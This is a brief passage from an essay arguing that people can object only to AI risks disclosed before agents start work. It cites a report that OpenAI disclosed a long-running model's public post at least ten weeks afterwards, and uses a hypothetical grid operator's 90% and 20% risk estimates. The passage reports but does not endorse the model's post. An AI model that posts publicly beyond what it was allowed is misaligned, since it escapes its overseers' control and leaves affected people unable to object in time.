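People can object only to risks they know about. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed the long-running model's public post at least ten weeks after it happened. Disclosure that late would be useless to the grid's neighbour, which would need to see the operator's estimate, including the 90% and the 20%, before the agents started work.
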